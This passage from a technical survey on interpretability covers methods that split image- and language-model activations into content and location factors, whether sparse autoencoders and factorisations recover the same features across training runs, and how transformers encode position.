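GANSpace (2020) flattened the whole grid into one long vector and applied PCA. A component could then have a different channel pattern at each position, so one edit might both turn a head and recolour its hair. *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) kept the grid as a three-axis table, or tensor, of channels, height and width, and computed a separate set of basis vectors for each axis.

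This allowed two basic kinds of edit. Adding a channel vector equally at every position mostly changed style, such as hair or skin colour, rather than pose. Adding a height or width vector equally across all channels could turn the head sideways or tilt it up and down. Multiplying vectors from all three axes gave further edits, including changes to forehead size. A regression then converted each edit into a change in the generator's input vector, and the generator produced the new image from the changed vector.

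To measure the separation, Oldfield and colleagues picked one direction by hand for each of hair colour, sideways turn and vertical tilt. They applied each edit to 100 random faces and used a commercial face-analysis service to estimate all three attributes. Editing one attribute changed the other two less than it did with three earlier methods, including GANSpace, though three hand-picked directions are a small sample. The method also cannot edit only the eyes, because a height vector extends across the full width of the grid.

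A second method came closer to that. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PANDA*, learned regions of the grid and appearances at the same time. With one row per grid position, their factorisation of image $i$ is

$$Z_i \approx P M_i A^\top$$

Each column of $P$ is a part, a non-negative map of the positions it covers. Each column of $A$ is an appearance, a vector over channels whose entries can have any sign. The small table $M_i$ gives the amount of each appearance in each part of image $i$. Training minimises a form of the reconstruction error that also pushes the parts towards being perpendicular. Two non-negative maps can be perpendicular only if no position belongs to both, so the parts spread out over separate regions.

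In terms of $Z = LS$, the location factor $P$ is the same for every image, and only the content varies. PandA therefore assumes that the eyes are in roughly the same place in every picture, which is reasonable for aligned portraits but not for most photographs. For unaligned images, PandA keeps the appearances fixed and refits the parts to each image.

To edit an image, they added an amount $\alpha$ of appearance $a_j$ to part $p_k$, replacing $Z_i$ with $Z_i + \alpha\, p_k a_j^\top$, and ran the remaining layers of the generator. This changed the colour or texture of a chosen region, such as a cat's ears. With a hand-drawn region, they could open a single eye. They found an appearance for "background" in all five generators they tested, and adding it to an object's region replaced the object with a plausible background.

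Oldfield and colleagues measured locality on 10,000 generated faces per edit by dividing the size of the pixel change outside the target region by the size of the change inside it. For eyes the ratio was 1.04, compared with 1.26 for the best earlier method, and for noses it was 1.17, compared with 1.70. The edits were more local, but the total change outside the target was still about as large as the change inside, though spread over a larger area. Strictly local edits also have a drawback, since removing a tree leaves its shadow behind.

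These edits come close to changing one property without the other, which is the strongest kind of separation. The architecture helps, because each position in a convolutional generator's grid mainly affects the matching patch of the output. A transformer's attention layers can move information between any two patches, so similar edits seem less likely to succeed there.

### Recovering location after factorisation

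Explanations of an image classifier usually aim to identify which contents led to a decision, wherever they were in the picture. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) criticised an earlier factorisation method for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as distinct concepts. A joint atom in a sparse dictionary has the same problem. CRAFT avoids this problem by discarding location before the factorisation and recovering it afterwards.

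The researchers cut crops from the images that a classifier assigns to one class, such as "parachute", and run the crops through the network. If the network is convolutional, they average each crop's activations over all positions. This gives a table with one row per crop, which NMF factorises into a set of concept vectors and the amount of each concept in each crop. If a concept looks incoherent, they take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer.

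To estimate a concept's importance, they scale all the concepts by random factors between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the variation in the classifier's output depends on that concept, alone or in combination with others. To locate a concept in a new image, they calculate how much each pixel affects the amount of that concept and show the results as a heatmap. One network labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow.

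Fel and colleagues tested the explanations on people, who studied a classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its output for new images. A score of 1 means they did no better than people who saw no explanations. When the task was to detect a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, against 1.34 for the best ordinary heatmap. Without its location maps, CRAFT scored 1.38, so it helped to show people where a concept appeared as well as what it was. The advantage almost disappeared on a task with leaves (1.15 against 1.13). On a task with two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87 and no method scored above 1.

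*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) uses a simpler method for convolutional layers. It summarises each channel over all positions, for example by its maximum or mean, then groups images with similar summaries. This keeps a concept from being split into separate groups because it appears in different places, but the summaries contain no information about location.

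### Training a network to be factorised

The methods described so far, including PandA and CRAFT, analyse an existing network. *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization* (Zhao, Kiblawi and colleagues, February 2026) introduced STELLAR, which instead trains an image transformer to output $L$ and $S$. STELLAR can't be used to explain how an existing network combines content and location, because training changes the network's weights even when it starts from an existing one.

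The motivation was a conflict between two ways of training image networks without labels. DINO, a family of models, learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture, which favours content that doesn't depend on location. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture, which requires precise information about location.

Let $t_\theta X$ be the image $X$ shifted by a distance $\theta$. Invariance to shifts means that the representation hardly changes:

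$$\left\|\frac{\partial Z(t_\theta X)}{\partial\theta}\right\| \approx 0$$

Reconstruction requires that a decoder $D$ can turn $Z(t_\theta X)$ back into the shifted image. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which $D$ can amplify a small change in its input, this implies, roughly,

$$\left\|\frac{\partial Z(t_\theta X)}{\partial\theta}\right\| \gtrsim \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}}\left\|\frac{\partial (t_\theta X)}{\partial\theta}\right\|$$

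The right-hand side is greater than zero, because the pixels change when the image shifts. One representation can't satisfy both conditions. Zhao and colleagues call this the invariance paradox. Writing $Z$ as a product offers a way out, because the product rule splits its derivative in two:

$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\,S + L\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta}$$

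If $S$ is invariant, the second term is close to zero, and the first can still provide all the change needed for reconstruction. But the split holds for any differentiable $L$ and $S$, so training has to make the second term small.

The paradox is less severe in practice than in the formulas, because an ordinary network can use different vectors for different purposes. DINO applies its invariance objective to one global vector per image, but it also produces a grid of patch vectors. In the researchers' own comparison, a decoder reconstructed images from DINO's patch vectors almost as well as from MAE's.

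STELLAR uses a standard image transformer with some extra learned vectors, 16 by default, that pass through the layers alongside the patches. Their final values are the rows of $S$. The location factor comes from comparing each patch's final activation $u_i$ with each concept vector $s_j$:

$$L_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(\cos(u_i W_1,\, s_j W_2)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\!\big(\cos(u_i W_1,\, s_k W_2)/\tau\big)}$$

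Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $\cos$ is cosine similarity, and a small $\tau$ concentrates each patch's weights on a few concepts. The entries in each row of $L$ are positive and sum to 1, so each patch is represented as a weighted average of the 16 concept vectors. The decoder, a six-layer transformer, receives only the product $LS$.

Training combines several losses:

- The reconstruction loss compares the decoder's output with the image, or in the experiments with codes that another network assigns to its patches.
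- The clustering loss assigns each concept vector to one or more of 16,384 learned prototypes. A balancing step spreads the assignments across the prototypes, so that they don't all end up on a few.
- The alignment loss compares two versions of an image, one of them masked or cropped, and trains matching concept vectors to have the same prototypes.
- A diversity loss pushes the concept vectors of one image apart.

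Alignment is what directly rewards an invariant $S$. The 16 vectors have no fixed order, so the method first pairs those of the two versions by optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets at the lowest total distance. If $\sigma(j)$ is the partner of vector $j$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{k}\tilde q_{\sigma(j),k}\,\log q'_{j,k}$$

where $\tilde q_{\sigma(j),k}$ is the balanced assignment of the partner to prototype $k$, and $q'_{j,k}$ is the assignment of the altered image's vector. There are also optional clustering and alignment losses for a global vector, which the decoder never receives.

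### How well STELLAR separates location

The researchers shifted a crop of an image by 5 to 30 pixels horizontally or vertically and measured the relative change in each factor after matching the concept vectors. $S$ stayed almost the same, while $L$ changed steadily with the distance.

This matches the pattern in the four-patch example, but the test is mild. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, with 196 patches in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the largest shift is less than two patches. A concept vector for "sky at the top" could pass, because the sky would still be at the top after a shift of 30 pixels. A second test used random crops that kept 50 to 100% of the image. The average of STELLAR's concept vectors was about as stable as DINO's features and more stable than MAE's, but an average over 16 vectors can hide changes in individual ones.

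An interchange intervention would be a stricter test. An experimenter would combine the $S$ of one image with the $L$ of another and check whether the decoder draws the first image's contents in the second image's layout. Zhao and colleagues report no such swap, so the evidence that $S$ and $L$ can change independently is weaker than the corresponding evidence for binding IDs in language models.

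The main results assess quality using linear accuracy, FID and LPIPS. Linear accuracy is how often a linear classifier using the network's features picks the correct class from ImageNet's 1,000. FID compares the overall statistics of reconstructed and real images, while LPIPS compares each reconstruction with its original. TiTok is an earlier model that compresses an image into a few vectors without separating location.

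| Features | Vectors | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, global | 1 | – | – | 76.46% |
| DINO, patches | 196 | 3.27 | 0.212 | 70.31% |
| MAE, patches | 196 | 3.02 | 0.207 | 66.32% |
| TiTok | 64 | 1.99 | 0.257 | 32.87% |
| STELLAR, base size | 16 | 3.06 | 0.208 | 73.26% |
| STELLAR, huge size | 16 | 2.60 | 0.173 | 79.10% |

The 79.10% linear accuracy and FID of 2.60 come from the huge STELLAR model, while every other model in the table is base size. At base size, STELLAR reconstructs about as well as MAE and has much better linear accuracy, though its accuracy is three points below that of DINO's global vector. A huge MAE reaches 75.22%, so STELLAR also beats MAE at that size. TiTok, helped by a larger decoder, has a better FID than either STELLAR model but a worse LPIPS. TiTok's reconstructions look realistic overall but match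 the originals less closely.

For the base model, STELLAR reduces the size of the representation by about 90%, from $196 \times 768 = 150{,}528$ numbers in the patch grid to $16 \times (196 + 768) = 15{,}424$ in the two factors. About a fifth of those are in $L$, which is needed along with the 16 concept vectors to reconstruct an image. Within the range of 8 to 24, using more concept vectors improved reconstruction but lowered linear accuracy.

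The ablations, all on the base model, show that the factorised form $LS$ alone can reconstruct images well, but its concept vectors are much less useful for recognising objects. Without clustering and alignment, FID was still 3.21, but linear accuracy fell from 73.26% to 52.07%. Removing alignment but keeping clustering made training collapse, with an accuracy of 2.73%. Removing the reconstruction loss lowered accuracy by less than one point. These experiments don't measure separation. The researchers don't report the shift test for the ablated versions, so it remains unclear how much each loss contributes to the invariance of $S$.

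STELLAR's accuracy also depends on its initial weights, which by default come from a trained MAE. Starting from random weights reduced linear accuracy to 65.28%. Starting from DINO gave 73.31%, below DINO's own 76.46%. The base model also scored lower than DINO on pictures of pets and food, which usually show one main object. Zhao and colleagues suggest that averaging several concept vectors dilutes the information about that object.

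A network like this is easier to examine because its decoder receives only $LS$, so the factors account for all of the decoder's input. CRAFT's factors only approximate the activations, and the classifier may rely on what they leave out. However, the network still uses an ordinary transformer to compute $L$ and $S$ from the image, and the factorisation doesn't explain that computation.

### Neuron groups in language models

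*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied semi-NMF to neuron activations inside the MLP layers of existing language models. In the notation above, $Z$ has one row per token and one column per neuron. Each row of $S$ is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and $L$ gives the non-negative amount of each group in each token.

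The rows come from many sentences, so a row number no longer indicates a location. If "Tuesday" appears early in one sentence and late in another, each occurrence gets its own row. The factorisation separates neuron groups from the inputs that activate them, but it does not separate content from location.

The algorithm starts with random factors and alternates between two updates. For a fixed $L$, the best $S$ has a direct formula, in which the small constant $\lambda$ prevents numerical problems:

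$$S \leftarrow (L^\top L + \lambda I)^{-1} L^\top Z$$

For a fixed $S$, each entry of $L$ is multiplied by a ratio that can't be negative:

$$L \leftarrow L \odot \sqrt{\frac{[ZS^\top]_+ + L\,[SS^\top]_-}{[ZS^\top]_- + L\,[SS^\top]_+}}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $[\cdot]_+$ and $[\cdot]_-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts. $L$ therefore never becomes negative. At each step, the algorithm keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each neuron group (5% in GPT-2, a small model) and sets the rest to zero.

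Shafran and colleagues used far less training data than a typical SAE does, only 200 sentences that a language model wrote about 20 concepts. They looked for 100 to 400 groups in layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They compared the results with those from large public SAEs and from small SAEs with 100 latents, trained on the same sentences.

In a detection test, a language model described each group from the tokens that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. Semi-NMF did about as well as the large SAEs, or better, and outperformed the small ones.

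In the other test, steering, the researchers amplified a group while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model then scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the described concept. Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. Absolute performance was modest. Each score ran from 0 to 2, and semi-NMF's average combined score in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in the best one.

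The comparison with SAEs isn't quite even. Each method except difference-in-means was tested on the concepts it had found itself. The semi-NMF groups came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts, while the large SAEs had to represent text of every kind. The small SAEs were trained on the same data as semi-NMF, but Shafran and colleagues report that training was unstable with so few latents and sentences. They also leave open whether semi-NMF works with thousands of groups. Semi-NMF looks promising for small, focused datasets, but the results don't show that it could replace a large SAE.

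Shafran and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 models, the groups of neurons for the seven days of the week shared a core, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. They take this as evidence that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect how the model builds specific concepts out of general ones, rather than being a by-product of SAE training.

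## Whether the same data always give the same factors

In the four-patch example, one factor for dog and one for grass reproduce the activations exactly, but so do infinitely many other pairs of factors. If two decompositions have different parts but fit equally well, we can't tell from the fit which set, if either, the network itself uses. Anyone who reports a "dog" factor or a "row 3" latent therefore needs to know whether a second run of the same method would find it.

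### Two factorisations of one strip

Let $A$ be any invertible matrix with $r$ rows and columns. Then

$$Z = LS = (LA)(A^{-1}S)$$

because $A$ and $A^{-1}$ cancel. For the strip with the dog on the left, choose

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The factorisation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\1&1&1\\0&2&1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

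One new concept vector is the average of the dog and grass vectors, and the other is half the difference between them. The error is still zero, and the new factors also pass the shift test, as SVD's did.

This is usually called rotation ambiguity, although $A$ can stretch and skew as well as rotate. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that it also affects the best low-rank approximation, which SVD provides. The ambiguity reduces to scale only when there is a single concept.

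### Conditions that fix the factors

SVD picks one set of factors by requiring them to be perpendicular. The result is unique apart from signs, as long as no two patterns have the same strength (singular value). If two do, any rotation of the pair works equally well. Unique factors aren't necessarily meaningful, though. For the strip, SVD gave two patterns, and neither matched the dog or the grass.

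Non-negativity rules out the average-and-difference factors, since a grass patch would contain $-1$ of the second pattern. In this example, it rules out every alternative except reordering and rescaling the factors. Some patches are pure dog or pure grass, so the rows of $A$ appear, up to scale, in $LA$, which must be non-negative. One channel is zero for grass and another is zero for dog, so multiples of the columns of $A^{-1}$ appear in $A^{-1}S$, which must also be non-negative. $A$ and $A^{-1}$ therefore have no negative entries, and two non-negative matrices can be each other's inverse only if they just reorder and rescale.

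The argument fails without pure channels. If the dog vector were $(2,1,1)$ and the grass vector $(1,2,1)$, NMF could also use $(3,0,1)$ and $(0,3,1)$, and describe a dog patch as two thirds of the first and one third of the second. Semi-NMF constrains the factors even less, because its concept vectors may contain negative numbers. Even on the original strip, it could replace dog and grass with $(4,-2,1)$ and $(-2,4,1)$, mixed in the same proportions.

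Sparsity can make a code unique even when the dictionary has more atoms than the activation has dimensions. If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active latents, gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that adds up to zero. The code is therefore unique if no such combination exists. This requirement, called the spark condition, applies when the dictionary is known. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the harder case where the features are also unknown, and proves that the data determine the smallest adequate set of features if, among other conditions, no activation contains more than a fixed number of them and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

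A third axis in the table can remove the ambiguity without restricting signs or angles. Suppose a second image has the same layout, but the dog is represented twice as strongly. With dog and grass factors, doubling the dog column of $L$ reproduces the change. With the average-and-difference factors, the first column would have to change from $(1,1,1,1)$ to $(2,1.5,1,1)$. No single multiplier can do this, so these factors no longer fit if the model allows only one multiplier per pattern and image.

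Such a model writes a table of patches, channels and images as a sum of $R$ components. Each component has a map of positions, a channel vector and a list of strengths, one per image. If $C$ is the factor that holds the strengths, Kruskal's condition, from the 1970s, guarantees that the components are unique apart from order and scale when

$$k_L + k_S + k_C \ge 2R + 2$$

The Kruskal rank of a factor is the largest number $k$ such that any $k$ of its component vectors are linearly independent. With two components, the condition requires only that the two vectors in each factor are not parallel. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes that the condition can hold even with more components than dimensions, up to $1.5d-1$ components when each axis has length $d$.

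Kruskal's uniqueness theorem applies only to a rigid model, in which every concept occupies the same positions in every image and varies only in strength. PandA also has three axes, but in its table $M_i$ any appearance can combine with any part. A change in $M_i$ can offset a change in the factors, so the theorem doesn't apply, and only PandA's other constraints can narrow down the factors.

### Disentanglement without labels

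The ambiguity is worse when a network can combine the underlying variables non-linearly. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying variable, such as an object's position, changes only one of its coordinates. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee such a representation.

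Their theorem shows that, for two or more independent variables $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. Suppose that pictures of a dog differ only in its horizontal position $x$ and its size $s$, and that both follow the same bell curve independently. Then $(x+s)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-s)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that took these two mixtures as inputs and first converted them back into $x$ and $s$ would produce exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method given only the pictures would receive the same data in both cases, so the factors it finds can't match both the original variables and the mixtures.

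Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. Seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, so extra information or assumptions can make the factors recoverable. Labels are the most direct source of information. Known relations between examples can also help, such as successive video frames showing the same object. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the activation is a linear mixture of independent variables that don't follow bell curves. Under those assumptions, it recovers the variables but not their order, sign or scale.

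*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to networks with non-linear decoders. If the decoder barely distorts distances, retraining gives nearly the same representation up to rotation, reflection and shift, and ICA can then determine the axes. On synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA was competitive with specialised methods. However, ICA assumes that the factors are independent, which is doubtful for content and location because, for example, skies are usually at the top of a picture.

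### Retraining the same SAE

An SAE uses sparsity to choose among decompositions, but the choice varies from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

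Latents have no natural order, so the comparison needs a matching step. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description predicted where the latent was active with 86.5% accuracy.

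Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the incomplete overlap to the training objective's many local optima. In the 2026 version of the paper, they add that TopK may make this worse because its output jumps when one latent displaces another.

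Agreement between SAEs also means little if they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that the whole Gemma Scope collection used a single seed. Archetypal SAEs are designed to make dictionaries reproducible, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to shared initial weights.

The latents that vary between seeds seem to matter less to the language model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent's atom had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This figure doesn't conflict with that of Paulo and Belrose, who used a stricter criterion, a different model and a larger dictionary. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

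Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents because these activate less often, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. Unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

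The individual unstable atoms changed from seed to seed, but together they spanned similar subspaces. This resembles the ambiguity of $A$, but confined to one region of the activation space, where the SAEs learn different axes. A claim about such a subspace can therefore be reproducible even when a claim about any single latent in it is not.

### Identifiable SAEs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, May 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. The paper traces differences between runs to three causes and changes the SAE to address each one.

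- Ordinary latents can't be negative, so a dictionary may need two opposite atoms for one direction. The new SAE keeps the $k$ scores that are largest in absolute value and allows negative ones, a rule called AbsTopK.
- Atoms that are active together may overlap too much, which leaves several codes for the same activation. A penalty in the training objective discourages this.
- A single encoder step may be too simple to find the best code. One version of the SAE refines its code in five steps.

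The overlap problem can persist even if every run learns the same dictionary. Suppose the dictionary contains perpendicular atoms $c$ and $p$ for a content and a position, plus the mixtures $(2c+p)/\sqrt5$ and $(c+2p)/\sqrt5$. The activation $c+p$ is the sum of the first two atoms, but it is also the sum of the two mixtures, each weighted by about 0.75. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so they compare codes as well as atoms.

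The restricted isometry condition excludes such cases. It requires that any small set of atoms be close to perpendicular, so that a code and its reconstruction have nearly the same length:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

If $\delta$ is below 1, only the zero code has a zero reconstruction. If two codes give the same activation, their difference has a zero reconstruction, so the codes must be identical. Checking every set of atoms in a large dictionary is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues check only the sets formed by combining the active latents of two inputs from the data. The training penalty approximates this check.

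They prove that two SAEs that meet this weaker condition have nearly the same atoms and codes if their reconstruction errors are small and the data are varied enough. Varied enough means, among other things, that for each atom there are pairs of inputs that share that atom and no other. A content that appeared in only one row would not meet this requirement. After the paper was accepted, the researchers translated the main parts of the proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They found that one of their assumptions about the data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

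On artificial data with 4,096 random atoms, the average similarity between matched atoms rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999 for the version with all three changes. Results were mixed on real activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. In the table, code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Network | SAE | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Atom similarity across seeds | Code overlap |
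|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia | AbsTopK and penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia | All three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK and penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2 | All three changes | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

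No version improved both reconstruction error and code overlap on either network. Most of the gain on Pythia came from allowing negative values. Adding the penalty reversed part of that gain, though it helped on DINOv2. The five-step encoder reconstructed best but had the lowest overlap. On Pythia, however, the numerical distance between its matched codes was 0.297, compared with 0.492 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that difficult optimisation causes most of the remaining instability.

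### Complete and sparse identifiability

Whether a dictionary can recover the underlying variables also depends on how the network encodes them. In *Complete or Sparse* (October 2026), Zhou and Klindt study this for networks trained to predict labels. They assume that the label probabilities depend on $n'$ independent weighted sums of the underlying variables, and that the network's representation has $m$ dimensions.

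If $m$ is at least $n'$, the part of the best possible network's representation that affects the labels is a linear function of the variables. If $m$ is smaller, the best representation is generally non-linear, and no linear method could fully recover the variables from it. In simulations with $n' = 8$, non-linear encoders did better than linear ones below eight dimensions but not at eight.

A linear representation may still mix the variables, so Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions for separating them. The complete case has exactly as many neurons as variables. If the variables and activations are non-negative and training favours small activations, each neuron ends up with one variable, given some further assumptions about the data. The sparse case can have more variables than dimensions, but at most $k$ variables are nonzero at once. If the weighted sums satisfy the spark condition,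 each activation corresponds to only one combination of variables.

The sparse case is the one that supports SAEs, but the theorem guarantees a unique code only if the dictionary is already known. When Zhou and Klindt learned the dictionary from simulated activations, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones if only one was active at a time. The correlation dropped markedly as more became active. Patches have the same problem here as in the theorem of Cui and colleagues. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that real data may not come from a set of true sparse variables.

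### Stability and truth

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "identifiable". A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the network gives the same representation, and structurally identifiable if it matches the variables that generated the data. Researchers can measure statistical identifiability on any network by retraining it, but they usually can't measure structural identifiability because they don't know the true variables.

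In the earlier illustration with 10 contents and 14 rows, the dictionary of 24 separate atoms satisfies the spark condition with two active latents per patch, and the dictionary of 140 joint atoms satisfies it with one. Each therefore gives every patch a unique code within its own limit on active latents. An SAE with 140 latents, only one of which may be active per patch, could learn the joint atoms on every seed. Its dictionary would then be perfectly reproducible, even if the network's later layers used content and row separately.

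Training runs with different seeds share the same architecture, data and sparsity limit, so retraining can't expose an error that those choices cause. Varying the width and the sparsity limit would be a broader check, but it still compares dictionaries only with each other. Testing whether the network computes with rows requires intervening on its activations.

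## Where transformers keep position, and which method finds it

To change a network's representation of a row, an experimenter first has to find it, and where to look depends on how the network receives position. Some transformers add a position vector to each patch or token at the input, so position is part of the activation from the start. Others supply position inside attention at every layer and add no position vector to the activation. In image models, sparse autoencoders have recovered position well when it was added as a vector and poorly when it was supplied through attention.

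### Absolute and rotary embeddings

Attention moves information between patches or tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each activation. It scores one patch against another by taking the dot product of the first patch's query with the second's key, then turns the scores into weights and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. None of these steps depends on the order of the patches, so a network without a position signal couldn't distinguish a picture from a shuffled version of it.

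Absolute position embeddings are the learned vectors that a network adds before its first layer, one for each place. If patch $i$ has content vector $c_i$ and position vector $p_i$, its score with patch $j$ in the first layer is, leaving out normalisation,

$$\big(W_q(c_i+p_i)\big)\cdot\big(W_k(c_j+p_j)\big)$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Multiplying this out gives four terms, which compare content with content, position with position, and each with the other. After the first layer, later layers can copy the position vector, change it or discard it like anything else in the residual stream.

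Rotary embeddings leave the activation alone. Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let $R_\alpha$ be a rotation by angle $\alpha$, and let $\theta$ be the plane's angle per step. The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is then

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

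which depends on the positions only through the offset $n-m$. Suppose that $q$ and $k$ are the same vector of length one and $\theta$ is 30 degrees. The score is 1 at the same position, 0.87 one step away and 0.5 two steps away, whether the tokens are at the start of the text or at the end.

Image models split the rotation planes between vertical and horizontal position. In the mid-sized models that Mannes and colleagues studied, each head has 32 planes, and 16 rotate with the patch's row and 16 with its column. The value vectors do not rotate, so position affects how much one patch attends to another but is never added to the residual stream as a separate vector.

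### Averaging over texts and positions

Averaging is the simplest way to look for position in a language model. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position vector $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ across texts, minus $\mu$. The context vector $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average across the positions of text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is whatever is left.

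Take two texts, two positions and activations with two dimensions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Text B | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |

The global mean is $(2,2)$. The position vectors are $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the context vectors are $(1,0)$ for A and $(-1,0)$ for B. Text A at position 1 is $(2,2)+(0,-1)+(1,0)=(3,1)$. The sums for the other three cells are also exact, so the residual is zero everywhere. This is because the network in this example adds text and position.

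We can add a third dimension that equals 4 for text A at position 2 and 0 in the other cells, like a joint feature for one content in one place. In this dimension, the global mean is $1$, the position vectors are $-1$ and $1$, and the context vectors are $1$ for A and $-1$ for B. The residual is $1$ for A at position 2 and for B at position 1, and $-1$ for the other two cells. At the cell where the interaction occurs, only a quarter of it remains in the residual, and the rest goes into the averages.

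The leak also makes the averages point in more similar directions. The vector for position 2 is now $(0,1,1)$ and the one for text A is $(1,0,1)$, so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. With a different interaction, where the third dimension is $1$ for A at position 1 and B at position 2 and $-1$ for the other two combinations, the averages would not change and the residual would contain the whole interaction.

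Each text has only one context vector, so in real text the residual also contains the content of individual words. A large residual therefore does not prove that a network multiplies content by location. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition*, which uses the same position average on images, adds the context vector to the residual and labels the sum "content".

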